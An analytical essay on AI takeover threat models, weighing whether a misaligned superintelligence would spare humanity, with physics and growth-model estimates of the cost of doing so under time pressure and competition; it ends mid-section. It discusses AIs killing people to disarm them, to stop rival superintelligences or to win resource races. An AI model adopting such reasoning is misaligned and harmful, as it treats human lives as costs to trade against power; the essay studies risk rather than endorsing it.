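# Whether small costs of sparing humanity become decisive under competition and time pressure

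## The argument that sparing humanity is cheap, and the objection from timing

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, seize effectively all power from humans. Most writers on the subject assume that these systems would be, or would soon become, superintelligent, meaning far better than any person at science, engineering and planning. Humans could lose power without being killed, and people who agree that a takeover could happen and would be a catastrophe still disagree about how many humans would survive it.

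Much of that disagreement is about how much an AI would lose by sparing humanity. Earth is a very small part of the Solar System, and the Solar System is a very small part of what an advanced civilisation could reach, so an AI that had taken over would give up almost nothing by leaving humans alive. If so, even a slight concern for human survival might be enough for it to spare them. Kornetzke (2026) made a popular version of this argument in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asking why a machine intelligence that found Earth a problem would stay there when it could choose from asteroids, moons and hundreds of billions of stars.

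Critics raise two different objections. Some argue that even if an AI would give up little by sparing humanity, this is irrelevant if it has no wish to give up anything for that purpose. Others accept that an AI that has already won would give up little, but argue that an AI still taking power, expanding its industry or racing other AIs would give up much more.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

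*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gave the basic case for expecting AI to kill people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, considered an AI that is indifferent to people and achieves more of its goals with more resources.

Such an AI would find fuel in the biosphere. Burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day, according to a figure Soares quoted from memory and had not rechecked. With that energy the AI could think or build a little faster, and a faster start would let its probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of reach. The Sun holds far more energy, but taking that would be lethal too. If the AI built a Dyson swarm, a vast number of orbiting solar collectors that capture much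 of the Sun's output, Earth would freeze unless the AI took care to prevent it. The Sun's larger supply would not protect the biosphere, because the AI could harvest both and would take the biosphere's energy whenever collecting it took less energy than it yielded.

Soares added that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thought the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to stop every attempt, or to harden all of its infrastructure against whatever they built next.

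The whole case assumes that the AI is indifferent to humans, as Soares acknowledged. Horse numbers fell steeply once cars arrived, and the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that cared about humans in a comparable way would not kill them. Soares thought that giving an AI even a tiny concern of this kind, and making it last as the AI grew more capable, was almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

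### What the optimists think it would cost

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied under the post that Soares should have discussed quantities. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that develops as fast as possible will wreck the human habitat, mainly through its industry's effects on the climate, so keeping Earth livable means going more slowly. Christiano put the delay at "more like a month than a year", and thought it would be hours or days if progress were as fast as MIRI expects. He considered the extra energy from burning the biosphere negligible by comparison.

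A superintelligence that waited a month would lose very little, because the resources at stake last so long. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years. Even if an AI's eventual holdings shrank steadily to nothing over one billion years of waiting, a one-month delay would forfeit one part in twelve billion of them, and the true rate of loss is slower.

Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimated that sparing humanity would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well below one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He also distinguished several meanings of "sparing". Preserving the planet would take the most resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruins the surface would take less, and keeping them only as digital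 copies of their brains might take about one part in a trillion. Greenblatt and Christiano are both well informed and roughly agree on the one-month figure, but it is a guess that neither derived from an engineering model.

Christiano illustrated how little a trillionth is by applying it to humanity's present resources, which gives about $100 a year for the whole species. People already spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on helping strangers they mostly do not care about, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He concluded that even a slight preference about human survival would outweigh what an AI could gain from the extra resources. But a slight preference for human death would also take few resources to satisfy.

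### What Yudkowsky answered

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, used a similarly small number but did not find it reassuring. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagined an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of collectors and asked how much sunlight it would lose by leaving a hole for Earth. Earth's disc has an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius, and at Earth's distance d the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore intercepts R²/(4d²) of the sunlight. With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

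Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had a fortune of about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The same fraction of it is $77. Arnault could afford to give that sum to any stranger who asked, but that is no reason for him to do so. In Yudkowsky's account, whether Arnault gives the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that humans could buy the sunlight from an AI. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is worse at producing everything, but the law assumes that both go on existing. An AI with no other motive would sell Earth its sunlight only if humans could use it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if they could.

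Readers on LessWrong, a forum that also carried *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, complained that Arnault was an awkward example. One of them estimated his charitable giving at around $100 million, which as a share of his fortune is over a million times larger than the fraction at issue. The complaint has some force against the illustration, but Yudkowsky's point was narrower. He was arguing that people don't give up even a sliver of their wealth for a goal they have no interest in. The point also applies in reverse, since an AI that wanted humans alive would not need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people's bodies need 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

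Yudkowsky and Soares kept to this position in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observed that almost no family keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house, even though it would cost next to nothing.

Both sides reason that an AI will spare humans if its willingness to pay, w, is greater than the cost of sparing them at time t, c(t). Here w is the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up for human survival, and c(t) is whatever it must give up at time t for humans to survive, whether in resources, delay or safety. Yudkowsky and Soares expect w to be zero, so any cost would be too much. Christiano expects that w could easily be above a billionth and that c(t) is below it. Greenblatt thought it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be an exception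 to this rule because it cared slightly but made a mistake or never got round to acting on so small a priority.

### When the bill arrives

The cost of sparing humanity, c(t), changes over time. Because death is permanent, w has to exceed that cost at every stage, not just on average or in the end. Whether humanity is spared therefore depends on whether w exceeds the cost when it is highest.

Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, discussed the timing of these costs under a post by Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which proposed that humans might bargain with a future AI for their survival. Shlegeris remarked that people often cite the sunlight an AI would give up by leaving a hole in its Dyson swarm for Earth, but "that particular cost doesn't get paid until late". Greenblatt placed the biggest costs during the takeover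 and immediately after it, before the AI has become very capable. He mentioned that an AI could greatly reduce these early costs by killing everyone and keeping scans of their brains, though this is plainly not what people mean by being spared.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI's slight concern for people could be enough to save them at one time and too little at another. Today, Earth already provides air, food and a tolerable climate. In an economy that is rapidly taking Earth apart to build a Dyson swarm, these would be complex and expensive products, and an AI willing to spend one dollar on a person's survival would not buy that person a place in an orbital habitat. Yudkowsky and Soares made the related point in their supplement that the AI begins on Earth, with the planet's matter and oceans at hand, and any decision not to use them up would delay it.

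Christiano had already accounted for timing, and he was far from confident that humans would survive. His reply to Soares listed the main reasons an AI might kill humanity, starting with conflict between powerful AI systems. AIs at war may have to develop quickly, or take resources from humans, in order to win. He wrote that going a couple of days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but can let one of them take a much larger share of the total. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The second reason was that weak AI systems might kill people during the takeover, either to carry out threats meant to make people back down or because they had no other reliable way to disarm them. The third was that an AI might want something other than maximum resources, such as to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, or might be so impatient that it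 found any delay intolerable. He thought simple indifference, the case Soares had written about, was less likely than any of these.

His remark about a couple of days contains two different measures of cost. The absolute cost is the share of all resources ever reachable that is lost because humans are spared. The relative cost is the share of resources or power that one AI loses to its rivals because it spares humans and they do not. Suppose that two AIs own equal industries, that each industry doubles every month, and that keeping Earth livable takes a month's pause:

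- If both AIs pause, each still has half, and together they lose at most one part in twelve billion of what they could ever have reached.
- If only one pauses, its rival doubles in the meantime, and the share of the one that paused falls from a half to a third.

In the second case, the AI that spared humans has lost a sixth of the total to its rival, which is at least two billion times the absolute loss from the same pause. An AI might care enough about humans to accept the absolute loss many times over, but not nearly enough to accept the loss to its rival. The example assumes that the gap lasts. If both industries later reach the same limit, or if the two AIs have agreed beforehand how to divide what lies beyond Earth, the AI that paused may recover most of its loss.

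Soares, though more pessimistic than Christiano, gives less weight to the danger that Christiano ranks first. He replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and he traced the difference to their beliefs about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. If one AI gains that lead quickly, it has no rivals to fall behind by sparing humanity, and human survival again depends on whether that AI cares about humans at all.

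An impatient AI could lose a lot from a short delay even if it had no rivals. In his notes, Greenblatt considers an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values by waiting a month. He adds that most forms of impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, since much of the value would be lost before it was complete, and would make the AI more willing to accept a deal from humans.

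Guarding against humans also takes resources early on. Christiano estimated that a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, who took his side in the thread, thought that even several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with the energy people need to stay alive. Both were describing an AI that already has an advanced economy, which an AI in the middle of a takeover does not yet have.

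Even if an AI would give up little by sparing humanity, three kinds of pressure could therefore lead it not to. The first is time pressure, if a short delay grows into a lasting loss or the AI cannot tolerate waiting. The second is competition, if rivals take whatever the AI gives up and no agreement binds them all to spare humans. The third is insecurity, as long as living people could still undo the takeover by fighting back or building a second superintelligence.

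## Physical estimates of what sparing humans costs at each stage of expansion

An AI that had just taken power would start with the industry humans built, on a planet where humans still live. If it wanted them to go on living outdoors, heat would be the first limit on its growth. Later it would have to leave Earth some sunlight while it built collectors around the Sun, and any delay would put distant galaxies out of its reach. Physics gives fairly firm figures for some of these losses, but others are guesswork.

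### Heat on Earth

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warm body radiates power P in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. For small changes, the temperature therefore rises by a quarter of the percentage by which the power rises:

ΔT / T ≈ ¼ × ΔP / P

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. It reflects some 30% and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which it radiates back into space as infrared. If industry released heat equal to 1% of the absorbed power, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, Earth would have to radiate 1% more, and its temperature in kelvin would rise by a quarter of a percent. The surface averages 288 kelvin (15 °C), so it would warm by about 0.7 °C. Heat equal to 1% of all incoming sunlight, including the reflected part, would warm it by about 1 °C.

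World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which is an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Six doublings would bring that to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and six and a half to 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, six doublings would take about 250 years. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates a robot doubling time "on the order of a year" for automated factories. If energy use doubled as quickly, six doublings would take about six years.

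The formula also understates the warming because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and, on central estimates, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. Industry at the 1% level would add 2.4 watts per square metre, which at the same ratio would eventually cause nearly 2 °C of warming.

Accepting a hotter planet would not give an AI much more room to increase its energy use. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) examines what steady exponential growth in energy use does to an Earth-like planet, from damage to the biosphere to the eventual loss of liquid water. If the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, industrial heat equal to about 15% of the sunlight Earth absorbs warms the surface by 10 °C, and heat equal to about 68% warms it by 40 °C.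 These levels are only about ten and twelve doublings above present energy use.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors, because they mostly divert sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, but they need land. Sunlight at the ground averages roughly 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and panels that convert a fifth of it would need to cover 30 million square kilometres to supply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. This is a fifth of Earth's land and about twice the area of all its cropland. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which competition for land kills people without anyone intending it. Region by region, solar panels and machine infrastructure become more profitable than farms, pollution that does not harm machines builds up, and most of the remaining humans starve. The scenario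 is not a forecast, but in it the first serious cost of sparing humans is leaving them enough farmland, long before anyone builds a Dyson swarm.

An AI that ignored humans would also reach the heat limit, but later. If it let the surface reach 100 °C, it could release about 1.8 times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, according to the fourth-power law. That is 180 times the 1% level, or seven and a half more doublings. This is roughly all an AI could gain on Earth by ruining the climate, and much of its own equipment would work badly in such heat. It could get part of the gain without killing anyone by shading the planet, since each watt of sunlight it blocked would offset a watt of waste heat. Blocking 5% of the sunlight would let industry grow to six times the 1% level at the same average temperature.

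### Building a Dyson swarm

Further growth has to happen in space, where an industry can keep adding surfaces to radiate its heat away. The standard model of that step comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper is about how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies and why none seems to have reached ours, not about AI takeover.

Their plan is to take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, which send energy back to the planet to launch more material. They assumed that:

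- the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface;
- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch arrives as usable energy;
- a tenth of this energy goes into throwing material off the planet, and the rest into processing it or into losses;
- turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years;
- half of Mercury's material is suitable.

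Each five-year round of growth is slow, but it makes the swarm many times larger. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels supply roughly 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power can launch about 30 kilograms of material a second, which over five years is enough for several hundred square kilometres of new collectors.

In the model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The finished swarm has about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the first panels, which takes 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. Four years before the end, the swarm has only about 1% of its final area, so Earth would lose little sunlight until then. This supports Shlegeris's remark that what the AI gives up to preserve Earth's sunlight, it gives up late.

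The model also gives a rough ceiling on the delay that keeping Earth habitable would cause. An industry at the 1% heat level uses 400,000 times as much power as the first panels on Mercury supply, so staying within that limit would not stop the project from starting. An AI that ruined Earth's climate could send a larger first shipment. At best, its seven and a half extra doublings on Earth would replace as many at Mercury, saving a little over four years at seven months per doubling. The true saving would be smaller because the extra growth on Earth takes time too, and there would be no saving if industry grew just as fast in space. The ceiling also shrinks with the doubling time, to seven or eight months if the swarm doubled every month.

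Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 years to dismantle Mercury may well be too short or too long. They mentioned that cooling the planet's core could be a problem, and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post on their model, calculates how serious it could be. If all of the Sun's output went into Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and the planet's own rock and iron melt at around 2,000. The launch machinery would therefore melt long before the swarm could deliver its full power. The post estimates that dismantling would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. By its formula, an AI that kept the surface below 2,000 kelvin would need about 850 years.

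There may be ways round this. Armstrong and Sandberg based their figures on iron mirrors half a millimetre thick, but they thought films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over struts, were more likely. If the swarm needed only 1% of Mercury's mass, the energy to lift it would fall to under 2% of the original figure, and the time from 850 years to about 14. The AI could also mine asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are small and spread out. The collectors would have to be very light, though, because the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

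The same heat limit would prevent an AI from quickly dismantling most of Earth. Dismantling the whole planet takes about 2 × 10³² joules, over a hundred times the energy needed for Mercury. With Earth's surface at 2,000 kelvin, the process would take around 15,000 years. An AI in a hurry might want Earth's crust, oceans and factories, but it would gain little early on from the rest of the planet.

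### Leaving Earth its sunlight

At any instant, Earth needs about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the fraction on which Yudkowsky's $77 figure is based. A gap in the swarm that let only this light through would have to follow Earth around its orbit. Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days, so they would keep crossing the gap, and each would have to move aside or turn edge-on as it passed.

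A simpler design leaves a permanent ring open in the plane of Earth's orbit. Seen from the Sun, Earth's diameter spans an angle of 2R/d, where R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. A band of that width around the middle of a sphere covers a fraction R/d of its surface, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is still very small, but it is about 90,000 times the area of the moving gap.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, which makes the openings too small. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from every part of its disc. At Mercury's distance, the rays bound for Earth fill a circle about 850,000 kilometres across. A moving gap that let all of them through would cover about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a permanent ring would cover 0.7%. Most of the light passing through these wider openings would miss Earth, and a second set of collectors farther out could catch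 it. Even if the AI never collected that light, a swarm that doubled every seven months would make up for a loss of 0.7% in about two days.

The openings would keep Earth lit, but the swarm would also heat it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, two-thirds of the captured energy becomes waste heat. If the collectors radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would absorb almost as much infrared from the swarm as it now absorbs sunlight, which would warm it by around 50 °C according to the fourth-power law. (The same infrared would make the freeze that Soares expected if the AI left no opening less severe, but plants could not grow on infrared alone.) To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to point its radiators elsewhere or put a screen between Earth and the swarm. Either would probably take little material compared with the swarm, but the AI would have to maintain it for as long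 as people lived on Earth.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a swarm made of solar cells, which work poorly when hot. Only a structure extending beyond Earth's orbit could keep the cells cool enough and leave Earth alive. A complete one would still warm Earth by 140 °C, as Thompson reports in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. Depending on the design, keeping Earth livable could mean giving up half a billionth of the Sun's output or nearly all of it.

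### What a delay costs in galaxies

Over the long run, giving up the Sun entirely would matter little to an AI. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimated that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are still within reach, so the AI would lose at most one star in 10²¹. It would lose more by delaying its expansion, because galaxies keep moving out of reach.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated how fast the reachable universe shrinks. A signal that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. This radius falls by about one light year each year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is three divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5 billion. About three of the region's roughly 20 billion galaxies become unreachable each year.

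A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy on average. Two years lose about one part in 2.5 billion, or six galaxies. A figure of 200 galaxies for two years has circulated online. The percentage given with it is right, but the count is about thirty times too high, probably because the percentage was applied to the whole observable universe. That has some 400 billion galaxies by Ord's estimate, but more than 95% of them are already beyond reach.

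Other cosmologists put the edge at nearly the same redshift, a measure of how much the light from distant galaxies has been stretched. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at about 1.8, as Ord does, and *A Map of the Universe* at 1.69. The latter also gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, towards the low end of Ord's range.

Ord's rate converts the optimists' fractions into delays. One part in a billion corresponds to five years, and one part in a trillion to a little under two days. Christiano's one-month delay falls between them. Even the four-year ceiling from Armstrong and Sandberg's model corresponds to just under one part in a billion. For an AI, permanently losing the Sun would be equivalent to a delay of less than a thousandth of a second.

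Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but the share lost per year would be about the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. Some other assumptions matter more:

- **Rivals in space.** If other civilisations had already claimed everything more than a billion light years away, a year's delay would cost about one part in 300 million, which is more than a billionth.
- **Unused starlight.** Stars go on burning while the AI waits. Ord thought this loss minor for a civilisation that could tap the rest of a star's mass, since stars turn less than 0.1% of it into light. An AI that could use only starlight would lose roughly as much this way as it lost in galaxies.
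- **Dark energy.** The calculation assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, no galaxy would slip permanently out of reach and delay would cost less.

The mass of the spacecraft could matter most. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that their full swarm could launch fusion-powered probes to every galaxy reachable at 80% of the speed of light with six hours of its output, if the self-copying machine inside each probe weighed 30 grams. Peters's smaller swarm would need about two days. With 500-ton machines, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper bound, the full swarm would need 11,400 years and Peters's about 95,000. The average probe would then leave about 40,000 years later with Peters's swarm than with the full one, a loss of nearly one part in 100,000. An AI in that position would probably build swarms around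 other stars first. But the loss from sparing Earth stays under a billionth only if the AI can shield the planet from a full swarm, launch very light probes or get its energy elsewhere.

Ord used the slow rate of loss to argue for patience. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of ever launching them, by one part in 5 billion. The same arithmetic can count against sparing humans. If an AI thought that living people raised its risk of failure by more than one part in 5 billion, it would expect to lose more from that risk than from a year's delay.

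### Stored minds, shelters and a livable Earth

An AI could spare humans to different degrees, and storing their minds would take the least material. Armstrong and Sandberg put the connections in a human brain at about 100 terabytes. The densest storage they could reasonably imagine, a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, the minds of everyone alive would fit into about 130 grams. At the density of DNA, they would take around 7 kilograms. Greenblatt's figure of one part in a trillion for uploads is vastly larger, so storage can hardly account for it. The figure matches the loss from a delay of almost two days, which the AI might need to scan eight billion brains. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt also counts an upload as survival only if the person agrees to it or would agree on reflection.

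The bodies of eight billion people use 800 gigawatts. Feeding them in shelters with crops grown under lamps would take around 10¹⁴ watts, if the crops turn 1% of the light into food and the lamps waste some of their power. That is five times the world's present energy supply, about a twelfth of what industry could use at the 1% heat level, and less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. More efficient ways of making food would lower the figure, and even without them, its share of the energy available to industry would fall by many orders of magnitude as the AI's industry grew.

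Greenblatt ranks keeping Earth livable as the most demanding way to spare humans, followed by shelters and then uploads. This ranking is probably right in the long run, because keeping Earth livable slows industry more than the other two options. At the start, though, shelters are harder to provide than a livable Earth, because Earth is already livable and its crops grow in sunlight, while an AI with only today's industry could not power indoor farms for everyone. An AI becomes able to build enough shelters at about the time its industry begins to threaten life on the surface. If it has not built them by then, it must slow down or let people die.

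The table gives the cost to an AI without rivals. Entries marked "calculated" follow from known physics and the stated assumptions. Those marked "model" also depend on an untested engineering design.

| Stage | What the AI does for humans | Cost to the AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry on Earth | Keeps waste heat to 1% of absorbed sunlight | Up to seven and a half doublings of growth on Earth | Calculated |
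| Industry on Earth | Feeds everyone in shelters | About 10¹⁴ watts, a twelfth of industry at the 1% level | Calculated, assuming crops turn 1% of light into food |
| Move into space | Starts from a smaller industry on Earth | At most about four years, just under one billionth of reachable galaxies | Model, using Armstrong and Sandberg's growth rate |
| Dyson swarm | Leaves a gap that follows Earth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, if other collectors catch what misses Earth | Calculated |
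| Dyson swarm | Leaves a permanent ring open | 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere for a point-like Sun, 0.7% for the real one | Calculated |
| Dyson swarm | Builds only a partial swarm of solar cells | All but 4% of the Sun's power | Model, from Peters |
| Long run | Waits a month | One part in 60 billion, a quarter of a galaxy | Calculated from Ord |
| Long run | Waits a year | One part in 5 billion, three galaxies | Calculated by Ord |
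| Long run | Waits two years | One part in 2.5 billion, six galaxies | Calculated from Ord |
| All stages | Keeps people only as uploads | About one part in a trillion | Guess, from Redwood Research |
| All stages | Keeps people physically alive, if need be in shelters | A delay probably under a month and very likely under a year, well under one part in a billion | Guess, from Redwood Research |
| All stages | Keeps Earth livable | More than keeping people alive in shelters, but probably still under one part in a billion | Guess, from Redwood Research |

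## Growth models: when a short delay costs an AI its position

An AI with no rivals would lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies by waiting a month. If it had a rival that did not wait, it could lose far more, because the rival's industry would keep growing during that month. Whether this loss compounds, as critics of the optimists often say it does, depends on what the AI gives up to spare humans, how fast industries double, and whether a gap between two industries tends to close.

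### What an AI loses to an equal rival

Suppose that two AIs own equal industries, that both industries double in time T, and that only one of the AIs spares humans.

An AI might give up some resources once, for example by leaving humans some land or ore, and so start with an industry smaller than its rival's by a fraction f. Both industries then grow at the same rate, so the AI always has 1 − f times as much as its rival. If it gave up 1%, it has 99% as much after one doubling and after forty. The gap grows in tonnes and watts, but the AI's share of the total stays at 49.7%.

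An AI that spares humans might instead grow more slowly, because humans take a fraction e of everything it would otherwise reinvest. While its rival doubles n times, the AI doubles only (1 − e)n times and ends up with 2^(−en) of what the rival has. This loss compounds, but an industry around one star can double only a limited number of times. The world uses 1.9 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶, about 44 doublings more. Over those 44 doublings, an AI that grows 1% more slowly ends up with about a quarter less than its rival. One that grows 10% more slowly ends up with a twentieth of what the rival has, and one that grows a billionth more slowly ends up with three parts in 100 million less.

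Human needs would probably not grow in step with the AI's industry, though. If people need a constant supply of power c from an industry that starts at size A₀ and reinvests the rest at rate g, then:

dA/dt = g(A − c), so A(t) = c + (A₀ − c) × exp(gt)

In the long run, this AI has 1 − c/A₀ of what its rival has. Supporting a fixed number of people forever therefore has the same long-run effect as giving up a fraction c/A₀ of its industry once, at the start. The size of the loss depends mostly on how large the industry is when the support begins. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take around 10¹⁴ watts. An AI would lose a twelfth of its position if its industry used 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts when it began providing this power, and less than a thousandth if its industry were already a hundred times larger.

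Lastly, the AI might pause. If it stops growing for a time d and its rival does not, the rival ends up 2^(d/T) times as large:

| Length of pause | Rival's lead if industry doubles yearly | If it doubles monthly | If it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |
| One month | 6% | 2 times as large | 20 times as large |
| One year | 2 times as large | 4,096 times as large | The rival reaches the Sun's whole output first |

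The lead then stays proportionally the same as long as both industries grow at the same rate. A month's pause leaves the AI with 49% of the total if industries double yearly, a third if they double monthly, and less than 5% if they double weekly.

The optimists expect the pause to be shorter if growth is faster. The AI would then lose less in absolute terms, but it might lose just as much relative to its rival. If sparing humans holds an AI back by k doublings, its rival becomes 2^k times as large whether each doubling takes a year or a week. Keeping Earth livable means giving up at most seven and a half doublings of industry on Earth, which would make the rival 180 times as large. The true figure would be lower, because an AI that had reached the heat limit on Earth could keep growing in space, and it would lose nothing if it grew just as fast there.

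### When growth itself speeds up

All of this assumes that T is constant, but growth may accelerate once machines can do all the work. In most economic models, a larger economy produces more innovation, which makes everything else more productive. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments, explains that this effect is limited today because the economy cannot manufacture workers. If it could, every input would grow with output, and output would grow faster than the inputs.

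The research nonprofit Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models such growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y is output, Y₀ is its starting value and k is a constant. The proportional growth rate is kY, so it doubles when output doubles. Output would become infinite at time t* = 1/(kY₀), so the equation must stop holding before then, but it may describe the approach to physical limits.

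If an AI follows the same path as its rival but runs late by d, the rival is larger by a factor of:

1 + d / (t* − t)

The delay stays the same while the time remaining, t* − t, shrinks, so the gap keeps widening. An AI that is a month late is 0.8% smaller than its rival when the rival has ten years left before t*, and 8% smaller when the rival has one year left. The rival is twice as large with a month left and about five times as large with a week left.

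Even a one-time loss compounds under this equation. An AI that starts 1% smaller than its rival reaches its t* about 1% later. If the rival's t* is ten years away, the AI reaches its t* 37 days after the rival. A month before the rival's t*, the rival is more than twice as large as the AI.

### How fast industry might double

If industry doubles every year, a month's pause leaves an AI with about 6% less industry than it would otherwise have, a loss it might well survive. The pause becomes decisive only if industry doubles within weeks, so forecasts of doubling times matter a great deal.

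*The industrial explosion* estimates an initial doubling time of about a year in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half the value of its own physical capital and so would take two years to replace it. The paper shortens this to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night under better management. The second calculates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. A $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 of work a year would need five months, but large numbers of robots would also need new factories. Including the factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human planning lower it to about one.

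Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from more detailed data. Damon Binder works for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, and used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Combined with figures for the equipment each industry owns, the tables give the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Binder's series on the subject, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, replaces every worker with robots and computers but otherwise keeps present technology:

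- With factories used as much as they are now, output doubles every 1.2 years.
- With factories staffed around the clock, as in a war, it doubles in under 11 months.
- After allowing for construction delays and for costlier mining and fuel, it doubles every 1.2 years with wartime staffing, or every nine months if the machines never stop.
- If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, it doubles every two years at present rates of use.

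The two estimates are not independent. *The industrial explosion* credits Binder and a colleague with the suggestion to compare factories' output with their value, and both estimates rely on statistics from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

An economy would also need time to reach these speeds, because today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest route from the present US economy, industry by industry. In this calculation, energy supply, the slowest to expand of the industries that matter, doubles about four years after full automation and again roughly two years later.

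Doubling times of a month or a week would require much better technology. In many industries, costs halve after a certain number of doublings in production. From these learning curves, *the industrial explosion* infers that the growth rate of the robot stock would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains, so the paper suggests that machines might ultimately double in days or weeks. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but robots would also need factories to make their chips.

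The learning curves allow a rough estimate of T at the moment when sparing humans first calls for restraint. Industrial heat would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs after about six doublings of present energy use. Suppose that energy use grows in step with the robot stock, which at first doubles in a year:

- If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, T has fallen to about five months by then, and a month's pause puts the rival 14% ahead.
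- If it doubles after every three, T is three months and the rival gets 26% ahead.
- If it doubles after every one, T is under six days and the rival becomes 40 times as large.

Robots would start from a small stock and might double many times before they had much effect on total energy use, so T could be shorter than this. Learning could also slow down. The range is so wide that a month's pause could cause anything from a modest relative loss to near-total defeat.

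### What it costs to protect people from the start

Some ways of protecting humans would slow growth long before it reached the heat limit. Binder's models give an idea of how much, although he did not design them for this.

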